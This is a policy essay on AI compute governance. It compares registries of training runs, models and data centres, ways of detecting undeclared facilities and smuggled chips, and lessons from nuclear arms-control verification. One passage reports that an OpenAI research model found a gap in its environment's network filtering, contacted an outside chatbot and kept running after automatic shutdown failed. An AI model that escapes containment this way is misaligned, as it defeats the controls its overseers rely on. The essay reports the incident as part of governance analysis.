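These timings suit a project that starts from scratch. A developer that gives an existing model a large new round of reinforcement learning can reuse the architecture and may need fewer experiments, so less time passes between the decision and the result. Such rounds have become major projects. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tightened security, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A rule requiring notice only of pre-training would not have covered that run.

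### Waiting until release

McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration but decided against it for now. Before training ends, a developer can't report the model's abilities or the computation it will use for fine-tuning. It would also have to register models it never releases, such as some of the GPT-3 family. They also argue that release greatly increases the potential for harm, because it lets outsiders use a model in ways the developer may not have foreseen.

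These are good reasons to require a full entry at release, but they don't rule out a short notice earlier. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could do harm before release, for example if the developer loses control of it during testing or someone steals the weights. They also point out that American companies must register a new drug before clinical trials and a pesticide before manufacturing it, and that regulators review nuclear facilities from the design phase. In the long term they want governments to have similar insight into AI development. They don't propose this yet because it would need more government staff and more cooperation from developers.

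A registry could also require an entry when the developer's own staff begin to use a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Where a company holds such reviews, the law could tie registration to the dated decision to begin internal deployment. By then the developer has built and tested the model, so the entry could contain most of what McKernon and colleagues want, possibly months before release. Developers would still have to file for some models that never reach the public, but not for every experiment.

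Internal use matters particularly when a company uses its models to build better ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. A confidential government registry might address that concern, since competitors would not see the entries. But knowing that a model exists is far less informative than seeing the evidence METR examined, and METR and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain about how to interpret even that evidence.

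### An abandoned run and an unreleased mathematician

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reported. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a fresh training run instead of resuming this one.

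A registry that lists models at release would never have included the abandoned model. A registry of runs would have listed its training run, if the job was above the threshold, and added a second entry when OpenAI committed chips to the replacement. Officials would have known whom to call and could have asked why the first run had missed its milestones. A cluster registry would not have changed during the pause, because OpenAI's chips were still there. Officials would have needed a separate incident report to learn about the escape.

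On 6 October, a few days after the pause ended, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. (It withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.) McKernon and colleagues define release as giving the public access to a model, directly or through an online service. OpenAI had published only the model's work, so it still had no duty to register the model, even though mathematicians could already read the results.

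A notice before training would have arrived much earlier. The largest runs usually take three to four months, according to outside estimates reported in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If this model's run took that long, OpenAI must have begun pre-training by early July at the latest, and probably well before, since it still had to do the post-training and produce the manuscripts. But the notice would have contained an expected amount of computation and a schedule. An official reading it in June could have guessed that a strong model was coming, but would have had little reason to expect hundreds of mathematical results in one day.

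The company's Astra model is a better example of what a second filing could add. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence this upcoming model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber-attacks in its safety framework. OpenAI chose to publish this, but the staged notices that Erben and colleagues propose would require a developer to make a more detailed submission at the end of training, when such evidence is likely to be available.

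### The time it takes to build a cluster

A cluster can give earlier warning than either a run or a model, but only while it is still being built. Epoch AI estimates that a developer buying tens of thousands of chips waits about half a year for them. A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips typically takes one to two years, and a very large one, with its power plant, takes two to three years. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year, so the warning should get longer as clusters grow.

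GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, reported that construction times in Epoch AI's data ranged from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Meta's Hyperion site will probably not start operating until January 2028, according to Epoch AI, so registering it in December 2026 would give officials more than a year's warning. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in only 122 days. If its owner had registered it on the first day of construction, officials would have had four months' warning.

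To get that warning, officials would have to tie the entry to a definite early event, such as a building permit or the first order of chips. "Operational" would be a poor choice because, as Epoch AI notes, some companies count from the day a site first draws power and others from the day the computers are online. Epoch allows 150 days between the completion of a roof and the start of operation, for fitting out the interior and installing and connecting the machines. Even an owner that filed only when the roof was finished would therefore give officials about five months' notice, several times more than a developer would give by filing when it commits chips to a run.

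This advantage disappears once a cluster is running, because the developer can start a new run at any time without changing the registry. Renting makes the interval even shorter, since Google Cloud accepts reservations for large groups of chips between six hours and three days ahead. Epoch estimates that customers can rent enough chips this way for a run of about 10^24 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the 2023 American threshold, but it is the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A government enforcing that treaty might therefore get no warning from construction schedules.

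### What the chips are used for

A cluster entry can be detailed. Epoch AI lists the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 megawatts of computing equipment and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Oracle owns that site, which is for OpenAI, and Amazon owns one in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic. An official could not tell from these facts alone whether the chips were training a new model, running research experiments or answering customers' questions.

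The uncertainty grows with the size of the cluster. The 90-day run in the earlier example needs 216 million chip-hours. Colossus 2 could supply these by using about 7% of its capacity for the same 90 days, or all of it for six days. A developer could fit such a run into a site that mostly serves customers, and the owner would not have to change any figure in the cluster's entry.

Good estimates of how developers divide their computing are scarce. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 at about $7 billion, with roughly $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for serving users. Most of the research money went to experiments and other development work, and only a minority to the final training runs of released models. These figures cover one company two years ago, and its number of users has grown a great deal since. But if this split was at all typical, most of the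 chips in a large cluster were not training the next model.

Developers can also quickly change how they divide their computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, while leading companies might keep increasing the computation in their training runs by a factor of five a year. A company could sustain both rates for a year or two by giving training a larger share of its computing power. If its largest run took 10% in the first year, it would take about 23% in the second and 52% in the third. The largest run would grow 25-fold over those two years, but someone watching only the clusters would see capacity rise nearly fivefold.

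A government could ask owners to report how many chip-hours went to each use. This might work in a company's own data centre, but a cloud provider often doesn't know what its customers are doing. Even the developer may find it hard to classify a job, since reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model. If officials wanted figures for each large job, they would be close to keeping a registry of training runs as well.

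### When better algorithms make run size a weaker warning

The size of a run is useful as a warning only if bigger runs reliably produce better models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that while this was true, regulators could follow the chips and energy a developer was gathering, use scaling laws to predict roughly what the next model would be able to do, and prepare for it. Caputo thought this period was ending because the gains from larger pre-training runs seemed to be running out.

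For a while the evidence supported that view. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from post-training and the move to models that reason before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A registry that recorded only pre-training would have given very little warning of o3.

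Then pre-training began to improve again, faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict instead that the loss should fall more slowly over time if computation grows at a steady rate, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of computation.

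If better training methods caused the acceleration, a regulator looking at FLOP would underestimate the new models. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz believes that much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. gw gives a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, released two years of research at once in about March 2026, and then quickly increased the size of its runs. On that account, a registry of runs would have recorded the larger runs but missed the accumulated research.

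The exact factor of seven may not be reliable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

Much smaller experiments provide separate evidence that efficiency matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the best-known public training recipe and data set from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the 2025 methods needed about one forty-fourth of the computation that the 2019 methods needed for the same test scores. The tests were fairly easy, and nobody knows whether the ratio holds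 for a run ten million times larger.

The importance of data creates a problem for a registry, because a developer can report the number of tokens to within 5%, as McKernon and colleagues ask, and officials will still not know how good the data is. A developer that throws out the worst half of its data might train a better model and report a smaller run.

Lowering the threshold each year would help for a time. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. To get notice of every such model, officials would have to lower the threshold by a factor of nine, and they would receive many more entries for models that were no longer remarkable. Erben and colleagues would rather use the registry to follow the frontier, so they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. This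 keeps the number of entries manageable, but officials would get no warning when a smaller company reproduced last year's most dangerous model.

Developers could also report a training run's expected loss alongside its expected computation. They can forecast loss from their scaling experiments, so they could include it in the notice they file when they commit the chips. An unusually low figure would alert officials to a gain in efficiency that isn't visible in the FLOP count. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.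 They would have less reason to do so if the figure went into a registry and triggered no restriction.

Developers' loss figures are not yet comparable, because developers divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. A regulator could fix this by having every developer measure loss per character on the same secret text. The regulator would still need later filings to learn what post-training had added.

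## Detecting undeclared models, runs and facilities

A registry holds only what people report, so officials need another way to notice what is missing. A large data centre needs land, electricity and cooling, which anyone can look for. A training run leaves traces mostly in the records of whoever supplies the chips, and a model that stays inside the company that built it may leave nothing for outsiders to find.

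### Finding data centres from outside

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, tried to list the world's leading AI clusters from public information. They ran automated web searches for terms such as "GPU cluster" over each 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, and used a language model to extract names and chip counts from over 20,000 websites. They checked the roughly 2,500 possible systems this produced by hand and added others from supercomputer rankings, newsletters and searches in Chinese, ending with 501 systems for the period.

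They estimate that the list covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2025. How much they found depended heavily on the owner:

| Company | Public estimate of H100s and similar chips, end of 2024 | Chips in the dataset | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000 to 855,000 | 118,000 | 14 to 25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
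| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Apple | 180,000 | None | 0% |

A search of public sources mostly finds what owners want people to know. Nvidia's customers often advertise their new clusters, but Google has little reason to publicise the chips it designs for itself, and the dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues contains less than 4% of them. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the main ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions. Pilz and colleagues kept their method for finding Chinese systems confidential, because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had since lost information or now served malware. A government that published its evidence for every unregistered cluster might lose its sources in the same way.

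Physical evidence depends less on what owners announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public listings of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, and recommends satellite images as an independent check. Epoch AI has built its data-centre database largely with such images. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers get their first leads from news, company announcements and social media, then study images and local permits. In Mississippi, they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, so they looked for newly cleared land, found some large buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

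Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The generators are usually diesel, so the owner normally needs an air quality permit. The permit gives the number and power of the generators and sometimes includes plans of the whole site. Dated images also show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs.

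The cooling equipment gives an idea of a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number of fans, and then calculates:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from everything else. The number of chips is IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network. If the researchers don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

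These estimates are fairly accurate. When Epoch AI could compare the cooling model's estimates with other figures, they were between 77% and 118% of those figures, although the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same cases. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling unit for another, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

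Converting power into computing capacity adds further error. By Epoch AI's figures, the Stargate site in Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. An observer who knew a site's power but mistook one of these two kinds of chip for the other would misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of 2.6.

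If the power estimate alone is wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the Huawei site could have anywhere from 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents. From outside observation, officials could be confident that a large facility was missing from a register, but they could not say whether it was above a threshold of 100,000. To find out, they would have to ask the owner or send someone to count.

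Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. Its database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% of global AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and on 3 December Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%. The 90% confidence interval for the December estimate runs from 30% to 79%, so it is still very uncertain how much the database misses.

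The other half of the world's capacity may be uncounted rather than hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing capacity. Still, Epoch AI, a research group with no legal powers, has accounted for nearly half of the total in about a year. This suggests that a government with access to every permit and grid connection could find most of the largest sites in its own territory.

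### How small a facility can outsiders find?

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, is the most systematic review of detection methods. They examined eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and asked at what facility size each method stops working. The methods include satellites, aircraft, electricity records, intercepted communications, ground sensors, interviews, whistleblowers, and monitoring where AI researchers go to work.

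Satellite images work well for finding data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a fairly small building. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source project, whose image-classification software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence and that intelligence agencies may do better.

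Whether detecting facilities of 10 megawatts is enough depends on the threshold. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only 29 days to perform 10^25, the EU's threshold. Satellites are well suited to finding clusters as large as those covered by the 2023 US executive order, but they could contribute very little to a treaty that registers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

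Electricity records would flag many sites besides undeclared AI data centres. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, so a utility could pick out a continuous load of 10 megawatts. But an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above that size, and even the upper figure is probably too low. The United States alone also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, as well as smelters, paper mills and large hospitals with similar loads. Inspectors could use the records to list places to check, then shorten the list with satellite images.

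All this assumes nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners are hiding them, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. That uncertainty would matter far more for a treaty than for a market registry.

### What cloud providers and staff know about a run

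Even when outsiders know about a facility, they often can't connect it to a training run. Pilz and colleagues found a matching cluster for about half of the largest known runs, and official confirmation of the match for only a third. These runs produced models that people already knew about. For a run that nobody has announced, the best evidence is likely to come from a cloud provider or from the developer's own staff.

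*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of large customers, as banks do. Before a customer crossed a compute threshold, the provider would establish who owned and controlled the company and ask in general terms what it wanted the chips for. The provider would keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as those with links to a company under American export restrictions.

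Providers already have the most important number, chip-hours, because they bill by the hour. If the developer of the 100,000-chip project rented its chips, the provider would charge for 216 million chip-hours. The chips could perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time at full speed, or between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 at the usual utilisation of 20 to 60%. So the provider could tell that the job exceeded 10^26 FLOP without seeing any code or data, provided that it was a single training run.

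Both conditions are hard to confirm. Serving a popular model also takes an enormous number of chip-hours, and some providers design their systems so that they can't see what a customer is doing. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster and how its chips are networked, which the customer normally specifies in the order. This would be useful evidence, though it is weaker than in 2023 because reinforcement learning has made training look more like inference.

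A customer could also avoid a reporting limit by dividing a project among several providers, as some bank customers do by splitting up deposits. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about such customers but warn that American competition law may restrict this. A government registry would avoid the problem if every provider reported its largest customers to the same office and officials added up each customer's computing use. This would go further than Egan and Heim's scheme, in which providers mainly tell the government about high-risk customers.

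The history of banking rules also suggests that providers would need a reason to comply with the duty. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. The EU's experience with summaries of training data, described earlier, looks rather similar so far.

American export rules still have a gap around cloud access. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats such access as something the rules might cover in future. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers have been using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A registry of facilities in those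 countries would not list these developers.

Customer checks can't help when a developer owns its chips, as several of the largest do. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might keep equivalent records on themselves, but leave the details to later research. The developer would then be checking its own compliance, and the records would mainly help an auditor who already had a reason to look.

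Electricity use is weak evidence of an undeclared training run. Epoch AI reports that large AI data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A rise towards full capacity would suggest that the chips were busy, but they could be serving customers rather than training a model. Heavy traffic between chips would identify a training job, but that traffic stays inside the building.

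The remaining option is to rely on reports from people who work on the run. A large project involves many engineers, and any of them could tell the authorities about it. Egan and Heim mention that Congress increased the rewards in 2022 for reporting money laundering, and a government could offer something similar for unreported training runs. If the registry is confidential, however, an engineer would not know whether the company had registered the run. The law could address this by requiring developers to give staff the registration number of any run they work on. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that whistleblowers are less promising for small facilities because fewer people work there.

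### Working backwards from a model's performance

A publicly released model is the easiest to notice. If a rule requires an entry for every model on the market, anyone can compare the products on sale with the register. But most of the rules discussed so far apply only above a compute threshold, and products aren't labelled with their training compute. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can count the parameters, but to estimate training compute they also need to know how much data the developer used. If the developer offers the model only through an online service, outsiders may have neither figure.

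In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben and colleagues raise the possibility of inferring training compute from benchmark scores. An analyst would take models whose training compute is known, plot their scores against the logarithm of compute, and fit a line to estimate a new model's compute from its score. Suppose models trained with 10^25 FLOP score 60 on some test, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A new model that scores 65 would then appear to have used about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and officials could ask why its developer had not notified the Commission.

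The line soon goes out of date. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer could reach the same score two years later with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. The officials would then base their question on a ninefold overestimate. The efficiency gain is uncertain and probably varies between developers, so there is no simple way to correct for it.

Changes in how developers train and run models make the method weaker still. Reinforcement learning can raise scores a great deal without a larger pre-training run, as it did for o3. A distilled model can score nearly as well as its teacher after far less training of its own. The same weights can also get different scores depending on how long the tester lets the model reason. And once most leading models score close to 100% on a test, overseers can learn almost nothing from it about the differences in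 compute between them.

A registry could improve the method somewhat. If developers of registered models reported their true training compute, officials could refit the line each year and fit separate lines for distilled models and for those trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. If an unregistered model scored far above the line for its declared type, officials would have reason to question the developer. A fine would be hard to justify on this evidence alone, but a high score may be reason enough to examine a model whatever its training compute.

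None of this works for a model that outsiders can't test, such as the one behind OpenAI's mathematical results. If OpenAI had also withheld those results, outsiders would have seen no sign of the model.

### Tracing chips beneath a registry of facilities

A registry of facilities lists only what owners say they have, so on its own it wouldn't show officials that any chips were missing. A record of chips would give them a second total to compare it with. Suppose a country has imported 500,000 AI chips and the registered facilities contain 450,000. The other 50,000 may be broken, resold, in storage, in clusters too small to register, or in an undeclared facility. If the record included serial numbers and the last known buyers, officials could start to find out what happened to them.

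*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds through modelling that developers could, at extra cost, spread large training runs over facilities below registration thresholds. Rahman therefore recommends chip registration and broader cluster thresholds.

Chips are easiest to count when they are new, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking from the factory to remain workable even as thresholds fall, because it follows each chip individually. If this tracking worked, governments would only have to search for chips sold before the records began.

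Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI that cover 20.2 million AI chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to a particular company. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners, and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is not reassuring, because it is ten times the number of chips in the 100,000-chip project.

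### What the smuggling cases add

Recent smuggling cases show how chips go untracked between the factory and the data centre. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly admitted for the first time that people were smuggling the company's chips into China, after long denying it. He made the admission at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

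Both statements could be true, because Nvidia often doesn't sell to the final user. Some buyers deal with Nvidia directly, while others go through server makers such as Dell or Super Micro, or through distributors who supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it intends to divert them. Huang told senators that Nvidia could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

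Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. NPR reported that Nvidia later learned Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Because the company and its data centres were already known, they could have appeared in a facility registry, but with whatever number of chips Megaspeed chose to declare.

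Quartz described a Justice Department case alleging illegal exports of $160 million in H100 and H200 chips. At about $31,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, half the number at which satellite images become reliable for detecting a facility. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. That many would be enough for a cluster at the American reporting threshold, though nobody has shown that the chips ended up in one place.

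Avellar and Grunewald looked for chip-tracing methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. The simplest is to follow a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records. They rate this as the least effective of their location checks, because smugglers can forge documents. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to Super Micro of using dummy servers with copied labels to stand in for machines that had already gone to China.

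They also propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which would let officials choose chips at random and tell the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner had diverted 10% of its chips, a request for 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had diverted only 1%, the chance would be 26%, and officials would need to request about 300 chips to be 95% sure of including one. Data centres already replace faulty chips routinely, so returning a few more should not cause much disruption.

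Another method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's profits. Nvidia is already developing such a system. Avellar and Grunewald warn that determined smugglers could interfere with the measurements, and recommend combining them with other checks.

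The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location check on exported advanced chips. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where the largest sites known to Epoch AI are. A domestic registry of facilities would therefore need its own record of chip sales.

Location checks also begin only once someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so they cannot locate a chip that disappears from a warehouse before then. But if a registry already lists the chip's serial number and last owner, officials can at least ask that owner where it went.

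## What arms control treaties chose to count

Arms control negotiators also had to decide what to count, and they usually chose something the other side could check, even when something else worried them more.

### Launchers, missile types and warheads

SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, counted missile launchers rather than warheads. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*), so negotiators looked for ways to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*). The 1972 agreement froze the number of silos on land and launch tubes in submarines, which satellites could photograph, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

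This left a large gap. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that both countries could still add bombers and fit several warheads to each missile. A country with 1,000 silos could go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without building another silo.

START I, signed in 1991, counted warheads indirectly. The two governments agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that number, even if it carried fewer. Neither side could test or deploy a missile with more warheads than its agreed number, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Each country could check much of this from a distance, because radar could follow test flights and the two sides shared flight data. They also inspected each other's bases.

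New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

Suppose a country has 100 missiles and 20 bombers. Each missile can carry ten warheads but carries four, and each bomber can carry 16 bombs but no cruise missiles. With its bombers fully loaded, the country would actually have 720 weapons, but none of the three agreements' counting rules would produce that total.

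| Agreement | What it counted | Result for this force |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Missile launchers | 100 launchers |
| START I | An agreed number for each missile, and one for each bomber of this kind | 1,020 warheads |
| New START | Warheads actually on missiles, and one for each bomber | 420 warheads |

New START's count was more exact for missiles, but verifying it required inspectors to look inside them. According to Baker, the host country opened the front of a missile, and inspectors counted the warheads under a soft cover that hid the warheads' design. Unique identifiers on the missiles made it harder to substitute one for another. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and in up to ten of those, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads. If a tenth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, ten random checks would have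 about a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile.

The treaty counted bombers' weapons by convention because crews normally keep bombs in storage in peacetime, so inspectors would have found few or none on the aircraft. New Paradigms Forum complained in *The “New START” Agreement* that, because of this rule, the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all.

Governments have also limited things they couldn't check. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited deployed warheads but had no verification methods of its own, so it relied on START I's inspections while that treaty lasted. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START I expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because of the cost of keeping its arsenal. Such a limit may work when neither side much wants to break it, but Scher and colleagues don't expect that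 to be the case in AI.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount that Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the limits, but without inspections compliance was hard to confirm. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months.

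On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Once Russia stopped admitting inspectors, the United States could no longer count warheads inside missiles, but its satellites could still see silos. An AI agreement might face the same problem. If a government expelled inspectors, outsiders would lose most of their information about training runs but could still see large data centres.

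### Nuclear material and the buildings that hold it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are keeping their promises not to build nuclear weapons. It mainly counts uranium and plutonium, because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb. They are also fairly rare and give off radiation, so inspectors can track them more easily than most materials.

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for one weapon. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Baker notes that critics think a bomb could be made with an eighth to a half of these amounts.

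Suppose a plant declares 100 cans, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium. The operator could divert a significant quantity, 8 kilograms, by emptying four cans or by taking 80 grams from every can. Inspectors choosing cans at random would have to check 44 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four empty cans, so it makes more sense to weigh every can quickly. A rough scale might miss the loss of 80 grams, but precise measurements of a few cans would reveal it. Inspectors therefore use both methods.

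Inspectors return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the nuclear material into a weapon. An AI treaty could set its inspection intervals the same way. A thousand H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so an annual visit would be far too late to stop a run of that size.

The IAEA also requires design information for each facility, such as floor plans, which its inspectors check during and after construction. Previously, governments normally had to supply this information at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for it as soon as a government decides to build a facility or authorises its construction. For a plant that takes five years to build, this gives inspectors about four and a half years' more warning. Baker writes that the IAEA found it already had the authority to ask for design information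 earlier but hadn't been using it.

When the world learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Iran was still under the older rule and could argue that its notice wasn't yet due. It accepted the later rule in 2003. In 2007 it announced that it was going back to the older one, but the IAEA said Iran could not do this on its own. In 2009 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, Fordow, shortly before Western governments made it public.

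Whoever designs a registry of clusters must also choose when notice is due. Requiring it at the decision to build would give the most warning of the largest data centres, which take years to finish.

### What inspectors at declared sites missed

Baker found no case of a government diverting a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under the IAEA's standard agreements. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria pursued nuclear weapons by building secret facilities, which the standard safeguards did not reveal. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to declared ones, but the IAEA learned how far Iraq had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

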